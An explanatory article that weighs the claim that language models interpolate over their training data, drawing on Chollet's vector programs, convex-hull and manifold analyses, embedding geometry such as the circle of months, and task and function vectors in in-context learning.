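# Language models as interpolators over their training data: the evidence from code, poetry, translation and other cases

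## What it means to say a language model interpolates

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. To interpolate is to estimate an unknown value from known values around it. If a plant was 10 centimetres tall on Monday and 14 on Wednesday, interpolation gives 12 for Tuesday. Some researchers and programmers think language models answer questions in roughly this way. On their account, training turns an enormous body of text into a continuous space, a prompt picks out a place in that space, and the answer depends on what training has put nearby. They use this idea to explain why models seem so good at highly structured work such as code, verse and translation, and to predict that models will fail wherever the training text contains nothing similar to the prompt.

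The best-known statement of the idea that language models interpolate is *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, which François Chollet published in his newsletter, *Sparks in the Wind*, on 9 October 2023. Chollet is the AI researcher who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. His argument rests on a few simple technical ideas.

### Tokens, vectors and uncertainty

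A model handles text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Byte-pair encoding is a common way to choose them. The University of Washington's *Tokenization* (2026) describes the procedure, which starts with single characters as tokens, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large collection of documents, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Frequent words tend to become single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. The mathematician Geordie Williamson, in *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), gives the example "I've never tickled an echidna!", which becomes ten tokens, with "tickled" split into two and "echidna" into three.

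The model's one basic operation is to assign a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their imagined model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Question answering works the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives "Charles" a very high probability, and once "Charles" has been added to the text, it does the same for "Darwin".

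No table of phrases could be big enough to do this job. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 160 quadrillion possible four-word sequences (Chollet, *Deep Learning with Python*, chapter *Language models and the Transformer*, 2025). Williamson searched Google and found no web page containing even the three words "tickled an echidna". A model therefore has to assign sensible probabilities to sequences that nobody has written. All sides in this dispute agree that models do more than look up stored sentences, but they disagree about what models do when there is no sentence to look up.

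A language model first turns each token into an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers, that serves as coordinates. RoBERTa, a small model that the textbook uses for practice, has 768 numbers per token. A stack of layers then repeatedly revises each token's vector using information from the tokens around it, and the last layer converts the result into probabilities. The space in which all these vectors lie is the model's latent space. A region of latent space is a part whose points lead the model to similar behaviour, though regions don't have sharp borders. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the tokens that came next in the training text become slightly more probable.

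The predictability of the text itself matters here. It is usually measured by conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token given the preceding text. For a single context, the uncertainty in bits is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible next tokens. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Jurafsky and Martin's four probabilities give 1.75 bits, slightly less than the 2 bits for four equally likely tokens. If, after "Humpty Dumpty sat on a", one token has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the uncertainty is only 0.24 bits. A text made up of these two contexts in equal numbers would have a conditional entropy of about 1 bit per token, the average of the two.

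For real English, *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports an entropy of 2.56 nats per token, which is 3.7 bits per token or roughly 1 bit per character. Letters and spaces drawn at random from a 27-symbol alphabet would carry 4.75 bits per character. Figures from a language model are upper bounds, since a better model might predict the same text more accurately. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that uncertainty keeps falling as the model gets more of the preceding text, out to about 10,000 characters.

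Scheibner and colleagues also found poems harder to predict, per character, than ordinary web pages or Wikipedia. Strict form evidently does not guarantee low entropy, which is hard to reconcile with the common explanation that models write passable verse because its tight constraints leave little to guess. The gap might come from the poems themselves or from how each kind of text relates to the models' training data, and the measurements do not separate the two.

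Predicting the next token can also require much more than familiarity with common phrases. Williamson takes a page from a graduate textbook on algebraic geometry and hides one symbol in the middle of a proof. Anyone can guess that the symbol names a point, but to know which point, a reader has to follow the geometry on the previous page. A reader who does so can be almost certain of the answer. Williamson concludes that a system very good at predicting the next token "necessarily has some sort of understanding". This argument is about what excellent prediction would require, and it leaves open how close any given model comes to that standard and by what internal means. But because prediction can require this much, the fact that a model learned by predicting tokens does not show that it can only do something shallow.

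### Chollet's vector programs

Chollet begins with word2vec, a much simpler program that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues built at Google in 2013. Word2vec gives each word one vector and adjusts the vectors so that those of words which often occur together point in similar directions. Surprisingly, arithmetic on these vectors seemed to track meaning. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". The space appeared to have one direction for gender, another for plurals, and another leading from wild animals to the nearest household pet.

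*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains why counting neighbouring words produces vectors that can solve analogies by arithmetic. In a simple example, each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. With the attributes "royal" and "masculine", king is (1, 1), man is (−1, 1), woman is (−1, −1) and queen is (1, −1), so king − man + woman equals queen exactly. Korchinski and colleagues assume that each attribute independently multiplies the chance of two words appearing together. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so vectors built from the logarithms of these chances follow the same arithmetic as the attributes. The pattern survives even when researchers delete from the training text every pairing of a masculine word with its feminine counterpart. This shows that the information about gender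 in the vectors is spread across the whole vocabulary and does not depend on a stored link between "king" and "queen".

However, the famous example is weaker than its reputation. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) pointed out in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that the standard software prevents the program from returning any word in the question. When they removed this restriction, accuracy on the usual set of analogies fell from 0.74 to 0.21. In most of the failures, the program returned the second word, giving "man is to king as woman is to king". With a rival scoring formula, accuracy fell less, from 0.75 to 0.47. The space does have a direction for gender, but adding it to "king" often moves the point so little that "king" is still the nearest word.

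Chollet next extends his argument from word2vec to modern models through attention, the operation by which a token's vector takes in information from other tokens. As Rigollet (2025) describes it in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, the model scores every token in the text for similarity to a given token, using learned transformations of their vectors. It converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, then applies another learned transformation to the tokens' vectors and takes their weighted average. If two of these transformed vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the average is (0.8, 0.2), a point on the line between them. Chollet describes the result as a series of "incrementally refined embedding spaces", each made by recombining the one before, in which related tokens move closer together.

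Mathematical results support the claim that tokens drift together. Rigollet shows that, in an idealised model of attention, tokens gather into clusters that last for long periods, and almost any starting arrangement eventually collapses into a single cluster. Measurements on ALBERT, a trained model, also show token vectors growing more alike from layer to layer.

It is the conclusion Chollet draws from this that needs care. He infers that latent space is "semantically interpolative", so that the midpoint between two vectors stands for an intermediate meaning, because each space comes from averaging vectors in the last. But a real model also has feed-forward layers, which Rigollet's idealised version leaves out. These take each token's vector separately and bend it with a nonlinear function, and no averaging across tokens is involved. More importantly, attention averages over the tokens in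 the current prompt. A blend of the words in front of the model is one thing, and a point between two documents in the training set is another. Chollet moves from the former to the latter without an argument. (He has in mind movement along a curved surface that the model has fitted to its data, which is looser than the geometric requirement that a new point lie inside the smallest convex shape containing all the training points.)

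Chollet also claims that the space is continuous, meaning that a small move changes the meaning only a little. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested a closely related claim in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*. On a smooth surface, the number of neighbours within a given distance of a point grows at a steady rate fixed by the surface's dimension, so an abrupt change in that rate indicates a kink. They looked for such changes in four open models, GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, and found tokens in each where the space is not smooth. The test covers only the input vectors, before any layer has revised them, so the later spaces could be smoother, but Robinson and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the kinks carry through to the output.

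The gender vector is a very simple transformation because it is just added to another vector. A model with dozens of layers can represent far more complex transformations, such as rewriting a passage in another style. Chollet calls these vector programs, which are learned functions that map points in latent space to other points. He thinks a large model contains millions of them, though he offers no way to count them.

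The model then resembles a database that holds programs as well as facts, and whose entries blend into one another. Because a prompt can land between entries, a user can retrieve things that nobody put in. Chollet acknowledges that some of these will be false, and he traces both generalisation (correct behaviour on inputs that were not in the training data) and hallucination to the same source. Part of a prompt acts as a "program key" that locates the program, and the rest supplies the inputs. His main example is a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare. The textbook has a shorter one, which asks how to sort a list in Python and tells the model to answer like a pirate. On Chollet's reading, the model retrieves knowledge about sorting and then runs a pirate-style program over it. Changing "pirate" to "buccaneer" moves the prompt to a nearby point and produces a similar but not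 identical answer.

If a prompt is an address, a user has no reason to expect the first one they try to be the best, and can search neighbouring programs by trying different wordings. Chollet takes this sensitivity to wording as evidence that models do not understand requests, since "rewrite" and "rephrase" convey the same information, and adding "think step by step" to a prompt conveys nothing new. The last example is weak evidence, because asking for steps makes the model write more tokens before it answers. Each of those tokens becomes input for the next, so the instruction adds computation whatever it conveys about the task. Chollet offers the whole picture in the essay as "only a mental model", one among several worth having.

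### Familiarity instead of complexity

Two years later, Chollet made stronger claims in *Deep Learning with Python* (2025). He ends the chapter on transformers by stating that a model moving through its embedding space cannot synthesise anything fundamentally new with anything close to human-level intelligence. In Chapter 19 he goes further, writing that whether a model can solve a problem has "nothing to do with problem complexity, and everything to do with familiarity", and that a model is "helpless" when faced with something that has no direct equivalent in its training data.

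Chollet argues that training fits a very large curve to data and then freezes it, so the model can only store and return what went into it, plus whatever lies close by. He calls this local generalisation. The model copes with kinds of variation that the training data covered well, such as a cat photographed from a new angle, and breaks down outside them. An image classifier that has never seen a sofa will label a leopard-print sofa a leopard. People, by contrast, can form a new model of an unfamiliar situation from very little experience, which he calls extreme generalisation. He thinks deep learning lacks the ability to recombine what it has learned into a new program on the spot, and he cites altered riddles and errors in long addition as evidence.

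Chollet's claim that language models only interpolate is aimed at models that simply run their frozen parameters forward. He treats systems that search or learn while working on a problem as a different case, and he includes OpenAI's o3 among them. O3 is a reasoning model, meaning one trained by reinforcement learning to write out long working before it answers, and Chollet credits it with the first signs of genuine fluid intelligence in an AI model. A success by a reasoning model therefore refutes the slogan, often repeated in his name, that anything built on a language model can only interpolate, but it does not refute his 2025 position.

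### Language as a map

A more recent version of the idea concerns the language a model works in, rather than the model. In *Languages as designed latent spaces*, a blog post of 22 July 2026, Joshua Barretto argues that human language is a latent space that people have built over millennia of observing and classifying the world. Such a space is useful because nearly every move within it produces something meaningful. Most possible images are noise, yet almost any prompt to an image generator yields a recognisable picture. Likewise, a fluent speaker who has picked up some jargon can talk plausibly about a field without any practical ability in it.

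Strict programming languages show the effect most clearly. Rust, Haskell and Lean have type systems, which are sets of rules that reject ill-formed combinations before a program runs. Barretto claims that almost every change these rules permit meaningfully changes what the program does. The language thus turns a problem about the world into one of manipulating symbols, which models are good at. This would explain why machines can now find proofs of old conjectures and counterexamples to them but struggle to fry an egg, a contrast that many people find odd. Mathematicians have already mapped the space of proofs, but nobody has done the same for cooking.

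Barretto calls language a "high entropy" space, referring to its density, the share of permitted moves that mean something. The term can be confusing because grammar and type rules make the next symbol more predictable, which lowers conditional entropy. A meaningful move can also be wrong. For example, a Haskell function can pass the type checker and still sort a list in the wrong order. In Lean, however, a type can state an entire theorem, and a program of that type is a proof of it. Barretto's argument is therefore strongest for formal mathematics and gets weaker the closer the code is to everyday programming.

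Barretto and Chollet also disagree about what a model can't do. Chollet holds that a model can't solve even a simple puzzle if nothing like it appeared in training. Barretto hypothesizes that a model may be able to solve a hard, unsolved problem if people have already built a language that covers it, but that it can't extend that language. His hypothesis has the advantage of allowing for new proofs.

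### Three predictions

The interpolation view, stated this loosely, could fit almost any evidence. It becomes testable once its supporters commit to predictions, and three predictions follow fairly directly from what Chollet and Barretto have written.

If a model's accuracy depends on familiarity, it should fall with distance from the training data even when difficulty stays constant. Given two problems that need the same number of steps, one common on the internet and one rare, a model should do better on the common one. Equal accuracy on both would count against the view, as would accuracy that varied with the number of steps but not with how common the problem was. Testing this requires a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the model's own results, such as the number of operations or the time a person takes. Chollet's wording implies a steep decline, and a small one proves little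 because any learner, people included, can be expected to do somewhat worse on rare problems.

If latent space is continuous, as the theory claims, small changes of wording should lead to nearby behaviour. Abrupt changes in the answer after a rewording that preserves the meaning would be evidence against that claim. But the same chapter in which Chollet places the pirate and the buccaneer side by side also warns that, for any prompt that works, some minor change could ruin the result. Neither stable nor collapsing answers can support the theory if both are taken to confirm it. The two statements can be partly reconciled, because a slight drift that is harmless in a poem may make a correct sum wrong. A fair test would therefore look at whether the output as a whole shifts gradually, and would score correctness separately. Robinson and colleagues' findings give some reason to expect jumps,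 at least around certain tokens.

The boldest prediction is that models solve only problems that have a close equivalent in their training data. One verified solution to a problem without such an equivalent would refute it, but "close" is hard to define. Chollet himself holds that everything resembles everything else at some level of abstraction, and a determined critic can find a precedent for any solution in hindsight. The test is informative only if someone says in advance what would count as a close equivalent, or if the training data is fully known. On Chollet's terms, the most telling case would be a model with frozen parameters and no search that combined familiar pieces into a method absent from its training text. This would not persuade Barretto if the problem belonged to a field with a well-developed language, but he would have to revise his view if a model invented the concepts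 that opened up a field where people had none.

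## Whether new inputs lie between training examples

The claim that models interpolate requires an exact definition of "between", and the usual one is geometric. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) used this definition in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* and argued that successful neural networks almost never interpolate.

### The convex hull

Under the convex hull definition, a model interpolates when a new point lies inside or on the edge of the convex hull of the training points, and extrapolates otherwise. In a plane, the hull is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. In any number of dimensions, it contains every weighted average of the training points, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. If the training points are (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2), then (1.5, 1.5) lies inside the hull because it is the average of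 all four. The point (2.5, 2) lies outside because no weighted average of ones and twos equals 2.5.

In a blog post that explains the paper and shares its title, Ruis (2021) uses this square to show why extra dimensions matter. A random point in a larger square with sides of length 3 has a 1 in 9 chance of landing in the small one. With cubes of the same side lengths, the chance is 1 in 27, and each further dimension divides it by three.

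Balestriero and colleagues base their general argument on a theorem they credit to Bárány and Füredi (1988), about points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. As they state it, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull of N earlier points if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly outside if N is smaller. For d = 100, the threshold is about ten trillion points. The theorem describes what happens as d grows without limit, so it gives no exact count for any particular d. It also assumes that the points fill a ball uniformly, which real data do not.

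For a single new point, this formula makes landing in the hull look much more likely than it is. Draw a small ball around each line from the centre of the large ball to a training point, with that line as its diameter. Together, these N small balls always cover the hull, and each has at most 1/2^d of the large ball's volume, so the chance of landing in the hull is at most N/2^d. With 100 dimensions and 10^13 points, that is less than 1 in 10^17, and an even chance would take more than 10^29 points. (A threshold near 2^(d/2) applies to a different event, that at least one of the N points lies inside the hull of the others.) The correction strengthens the case against geometric interpolation, and Balestriero and colleagues write later in the paper that the number of samples must be of the order of 2^d.

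Real data may have far fewer degrees of freedom than their raw dimensions suggest, but the number of samples needed for new points to lie between existing ones depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data. Balestriero and colleagues generated points along a curve, so that a single number fixed each point's position, and let the curve bend through more and more dimensions. The number of samples needed still grew exponentially. When they placed the data in a flat four-dimensional space instead, adding surrounding dimensions made no difference.

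A circle shows how curvature can put new inputs outside the convex hull of the training examples. One number, the angle, locates any point on the circle, but a straight line between two of its points passes through the inside. A new point on the circle therefore always lies outside the hull, however many training points there are.

Balestriero and colleagues then tested images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (a million larger ones). They ran the images through ResNet18, a network already trained on ImageNet that represents each image as 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

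| Test images inside the hull | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The MNIST figure at 30 dimensions varied by about 12 points either way between runs. The result also depends on the representation. When a random linear projection of the pixels replaced the network, 15% of CIFAR and 22% of ImageNet test images were still inside at 30 dimensions. But 30 is a small fraction of 512, and the share of images inside falls steeply in every series as the number of dimensions grows.

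Networks classify such images well, so lying outside the hull does not by itself predict failure. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) still predicts that language models will "fail catastrophically" on tasks whose parameter combinations lie outside the hull of the training examples, and uses this rule to explain why a model failed on a short-circuit experiment. The rule may be sensible for an experiment with three or four settings, where a modest number of examples can fill the space. But language models represent text in hundreds of dimensions, where the rule would predict catastrophic failure on nearly every prompt.

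### Chollet's reply

Chollet answered in October 2021 that by interpolation he means moving along a manifold that the model has learned, not along straight lines between data points. A manifold is a curved space that looks flat from close up, like the surface of the Earth. *Deep Learning with Python* illustrates the difference with handwritten digits. Averaging the pixels of two digits usually gives something that is not a digit. But a path along the manifold of digits turns one into the other through a series of small changes, with every intermediate shape still looking like a digit or nearly so.

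The book extends this to all natural data, including language, and calls it the manifold hypothesis. One argument for it is that a network trained on MNIST digits with shuffled labels can still learn to reproduce those labels, but gets no better at labelling new images. The ability to generalise must therefore come largely from structure in the data. This is a good argument for structure of some kind, but it gives no reason to think the structure is a smooth surface, least of all in text.

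Chollet's reply is compatible with the theorem. A new point on a circle lies outside the hull of the training points but between its two neighbours along the curve, so it counts as extrapolation in the geometric sense and interpolation in the broad one. For this reason, Freeborn (2026) concludes in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that both sides are probably right. He thinks most predictions by neural networks fall outside the hull but close to the manifold, and that networks are probably poor at extrapolating beyond the manifold.

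Whether a point lies on the manifold is harder to test than whether it lies in the hull, which anyone with the training data can calculate. Testing the manifold version requires specifying which manifold is meant and how far from the data a point can be before it counts as off the manifold. Without those two decisions, the theory predicts nothing, because a defender can place every success on the manifold and every failure off it.

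Whether a new input lies between training examples can depend on how the inputs are represented. Freeborn recounts an experiment in which Gary Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. The network worked for nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones. On a number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, so this is a failure to interpolate. But in binary every even number ends in 0, so if each binary digit is a separate coordinate, all odd numbers lie outside the range of the training data. The same failure can therefore count for or against the theory, depending on how the numbers are written.

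Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, made the reply testable by specifying a manifold. He took small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and examined the last layer before the decision, which represents each image as 128 numbers. He then trained an autoencoder, a second network that compresses its input through a narrow bottleneck and reconstructs it. If the first network classified images just as well from the reconstructed numbers, the bottleneck had kept everything needed for classification. A bottleneck of four to eight numbers was enough. Most test images lay inside the hull of the training images in that smaller space, and the better networks needed fewer dimensions.

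Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight standard techniques. Many corners then appeared to lie between others, which shows that reducing the number of dimensions can create the appearance of interpolation. Bonnasse-Gahot's check on accuracy partly answers this concern, because it shows that his compression lost little of the information the classifier used. But one would expect a layer that only has to separate ten categories to need few dimensions. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so it may need more.

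His more useful finding is that a test image's closeness to the training images predicted correct classification better than whether it lay inside the hull. One would expect this from Chollet's idea of local generalisation, and it doesn't require a sharp boundary between interpolation and extrapolation.

### Between one word and the next

The idea of interpolation is harder to apply to text than to images. A photograph can get slightly brighter, but no English word is halfway between "apples" and "bananas", and a prompt consists of whole tokens. Any continuity must therefore be inside the model. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) looked for it by giving six trained models, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral, inputs that no user could type, without changing the models' parameters.

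In one set of experiments, they replaced a word with a weighted average of the vectors for "apples" and "bananas". When they asked Llama 3 whether this blend was red, the probabilities shifted smoothly from yes to no as the share of banana increased. The model answered yes for every blend when asked whether it was a fruit. When asked for its most common colour, Llama 3, Gemma 1 and Mistral answered "green" for blends in the middle, though they answered "red" for apples and "yellow" for bananas.

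In another set of experiments, Marro and colleagues shortened words by multiplying each token's contribution to attention by a "duration", normally 1, which they could reduce to a fraction. They gave Llama 3 a sentence containing the word "apple" four times and asked how many fruits the sentence mentioned. As they reduced the duration of the four words, the most probable answer moved from 4 to 3, 2 and then 1. Across 200 such counting tasks, they found on average 190% more distinct answers than they would expect if a model treated tokens as indivisible units. The effect was similar when they shortened whole sentences about items that a character had bought.

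Some of this smoothness is expected, because a neural network of this kind is a continuous mathematical function, so a small enough change in its input vectors must produce a small change in its output probabilities. It is more interesting that the model treats the points in between as sensible things, since nothing in training required it to treat the average of two fruits as a fruit. The answer "green" may simply reflect what the two words share, since both apples and unripe bananas are often green.

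The results support Chollet's claim that latent space is continuous, but only along the lines that Marro and colleagues tested. They are compatible with the kinks that Robinson and colleagues found around certain tokens, because a continuous function can still change very abruptly. They also do not settle whether real prompts lie between training texts, because Marro and colleagues blended words within a single prompt.

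### The circle of months

In large language models, the vectors for the twelve months form a circle in calendar order, which is some of the best evidence that a curved space arises from text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, ICML 2026) traces the circle to a regularity in the training text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the time between them, so March and April appear together about as often as August and September.

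Karkada and colleagues prove that if the link between two months depends only on the interval between them, simple word vectors, the kind that word2vec produces from counts of neighbouring words, arrange the months in a circle. The two strongest coordinates of month number m are proportional to the cosine and sine of 30m degrees, which gives twelve evenly spaced points. Weaker coordinates repeat the pattern at higher frequencies and add ripples. The same reasoning predicts an open curve for historical years, which do not repeat in a cycle. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside a large language model.

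They then removed the most direct evidence from a table of how often 25,000 words occur near one another in English Wikipedia. They erased the entries for every pair of months, as if no two months had ever appeared together. Word vectors built from the remaining table still arranged the months in a circle in the correct order (the plot leaves out May, which is also a verb), and they came close to reproducing the erased entries.

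The missing information can be recovered because many other words also indicate the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" more often with August. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. Korchinski and colleagues rely on the same kind of redundancy to explain the "king" and "queen" analogy, which also survives when paired words are removed.

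This result supports the interpolation view in a way that Chollet's reply alone did not. The manifold's shape follows from statistics of the text that anyone can count, so a defender does not pick it after seeing the model's answers. April lies between March and May along the circle but off the straight line that joins them, as movement on a manifold requires.

The result also makes it much harder to judge whether a problem is familiar to a model. The order of April and May can still be inferred from thousands of sentences about snow, harvests and holidays in the altered text. But a person who searched that text for a passage linking the two months would find none, and might conclude that any knowledge of their order must go beyond the training data. Finding no similar sentences therefore does not show that a problem is new to a model. However, Karkada and colleagues tested the deletion on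 simple word vectors, not on a large language model retrained on the altered text.

### How much the training text leaves open

For most text, nobody can derive the manifold as neatly as for the months. Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, do without one by measuring how far the training text determines a model's behaviour on other prompts. They adapt this measure, which they call extrapolation uncertainty, from earlier work on statistical regression.

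Models of the same design can make identical predictions for every prompt in the training text and still disagree on other prompts. One model might give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, while another gives each 0.5, a disagreement of 0.4. The extrapolation uncertainty at distance δ is the largest disagreement between any two such models on any prompt within δ of the training text. It is zero by definition at a distance of zero, and it never falls as the distance grows. Cen and colleagues use the word interpolation only for the zero case, a stricter sense than either the geometric or the broad one.

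The definition treats the question as a matter of degree rather than yes or no, and it explicitly requires someone to choose how to measure distance. One suggested measure is the number of positions at which two prompts have different tokens. By that measure, questions about the capitals of Austria and Australia could be one token apart despite having different answers, while two wordings of the same question could be far apart. A distance based on meaning would be better, but defining one runs into much of the same difficulty as Chollet's manifold.

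Low uncertainty also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because models can agree and all be wrong. Cen and colleagues propose lowering uncertainty by randomly altering each prompt before the model predicts the next token, for example by inserting synonyms. They prove that the uncertainty disappears if altering every unfamiliar prompt gives exactly the same random results as altering some familiar one. The model then treats the two prompts identically, which helps if they mean the same thing but causes errors if they need different answers, as when one asks about Austria and the other about Australia. In tests on three small models, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters, the method generally produced text closer to human writing, including on kinds of text that were not in the training set. The tests did not measure the uncertainty itself.

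## How a prompt selects a task: rewriting a poem in Shakespeare's style

In Chollet's Shakespeare prompt, the request to rewrite something in someone's style is the program key, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are both inputs. The same program would presumably also work for Milton. A model's design doesn't separate keys from inputs, because the prompt is a single sequence of tokens that all pass through the same layers. If some words act as a key and others as data, the model must have learned to treat them differently, and the key should have a detectable effect on the model's vectors.

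Researchers have made the idea of matching a prompt to a region precise in two ways. They have described, in terms of probability, what a good predictor must infer from the prompt, and they have looked for the vectors that encode the result of that inference.

### Inferring the hidden task

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from the prompt alone, with no change to its parameters. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain it as a by-product of learning to predict documents. On their account, a hidden concept, such as "short biography", lies behind each document and shapes what follows what. To predict the middle of a biography well, a model has to work out that the text is a biography. It does the same with a prompt, and its prediction is an average over all the concepts that the prompt might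 come from:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt), summed over all concepts.

Xie and colleagues write this as an integral. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) writes it as a sum and includes style among the possible hidden concepts. The last factor comes from Bayes' rule. It is a concept's prior (how common the concept is) multiplied by its likelihood (how probable the prompt would be under that concept), rescaled so that the values for all concepts sum to one.

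Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has only two concepts, code with a prior of 0.1 and prose with a prior of 0.9. The opening "def add(a, b):" has a likelihood of 0.02 under code and 0.00001 under prose. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.002 for code and 0.000009 for prose, so this one line raises the probability of code from 10% to 0.002 / 0.002009, or about 99.6%.

The opening "Return the" could begin a comment in a program or a note to a neighbour. Suppose its likelihood is 0.0003 under code and 0.0001 under prose. Multiplying these by prior probabilities of 0.1 for code and 0.9 for prose gives 0.00003 and 0.00009, so the probability of code is only 25%. The model's prediction then mixes the two. If the next word is "value" with a probability of 0.4 in code and 0.01 in prose, the model gives it a probability of 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.01, or about 0.11. Once "value"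 is in the text, the same arithmetic raises the probability of code to 93%, so the text will probably continue as code.

A vague prompt often leads to one task or another, partly by chance, rather than a blend. In Chollet's account, by contrast, a prompt can land between two programs, and the model then runs something intermediate. Both accounts can be right, for different kinds of concept. Xie and colleagues prove that when concepts are distinct enough, adding examples to the prompt eventually identifies the right one. If each example is ten times as probable under the right concept as under a rival, a concept that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 reaches even odds after three examples and 1,000 to 1 in its favour after six. When concepts differ by degrees, as styles do, examples may never rule out the most similar ones, though longer examples still reduce the error.

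The main difficulty in the proof is that prompts made of examples are unlike ordinary documents. A biography usually moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, but a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" jumps from a nationality to a new name, which biographies rarely do. Xie and colleagues show that the model still infers the concept if each example gives more information about it than these jumps take away.

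The theory assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly and that the concept behind the prompt was already in that text. The second assumption is very close to the interpolation view itself, so the theory cannot be evidence for that view. Xie and colleagues tested the theory on small networks trained on an artificial dataset. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the data. The theory does not explain why larger networks learned better from prompts even when they predicted the training text no better than smaller ones.

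### A task as a single vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, looked for a vector inside the model that specifies the task. They gave models prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the right answer is "Yellow". To separate the task from the query, they put a dummy query ("Plum →") after the examples and copied the vector of its arrow from a middle layer. They then ran the model on a new query with no examples and replaced the arrow's vector at the same layer with the copy.

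The second run doesn't use the examples, so all the information about the task has to come from that one vector. Across 18 tasks and seven open models, this procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models reached with the examples in the prompt. Without the copied vector, accuracy was 10 to 20%.

Hendel and colleagues also made 50 vectors for each task, using different examples and dummy queries. On a two-dimensional plot, each task's vectors formed their own cluster, with related tasks near one another. The vectors were also closer together within tasks than between them, which matters because such plots can exaggerate clusters. The clusters are fairly literally regions of latent space. A vector from one region could override the prompt. When the prompt's examples turned present-tense verbs into the past tense but Hendel and colleagues inserted the vector for "-ing" forms, the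 model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced the information to particular attention heads, the separate attention operations that run side by side in each layer. They gave a model examples with shuffled answers, which made the task hard to infer. Then they replaced a single head's output with its average output on correct examples and measured how much more probable the right answer became. From the 448 heads in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they chose the ten with the largest effect and added up their average outputs for a task. They call the sum a function vector.

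With no examples in the prompt, adding this vector about a third of the way through the layers raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. For the largest version of Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries the model gets right when given ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Without a vector, GPT-J continued 'The word "daily" means' with "every day". With the English-to-French vector, it wrote "tous les jours".

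This is close to what Chollet means by a program key. The vector is not the whole program, since adding it in a late layer has little effect, which suggests that the layers in between do much of the computation. It also can't be a simple offset like the one from "king" to "queen", because a program for opposites has to work in both directions. If a fixed step led from "hot" to "cold", taking the same step from "cold" would lead further away from "hot".

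If programs share a continuous space, arithmetic on their addresses should sometimes produce the address of another program. Todd and colleagues took the vector for naming the capital of the first country in a list, added the vector for copying the last item, and subtracted the vector for copying the first. With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country with 60% accuracy, compared with 32% when it was given ten examples of the task. The same arithmetic produced only 6% accuracy at translating the last word into French, compared with 45% from examples. The combined vectors beat the examples on three of eight tasks. The space of programs therefore has some of the structure that Chollet describes, but a user could not rely on it to combine any two programs.

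The prompts in these experiments consist of examples, whereas Chollet's is an instruction. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". These vectors also raised accuracy on a set of 50 tasks, from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, but they came mostly from different heads than the vectors extracted from examples. The 20 most important heads for each kind of prompt had only seven in common in Llama models with 3 billion parameters, and only four in those with 8 billion.

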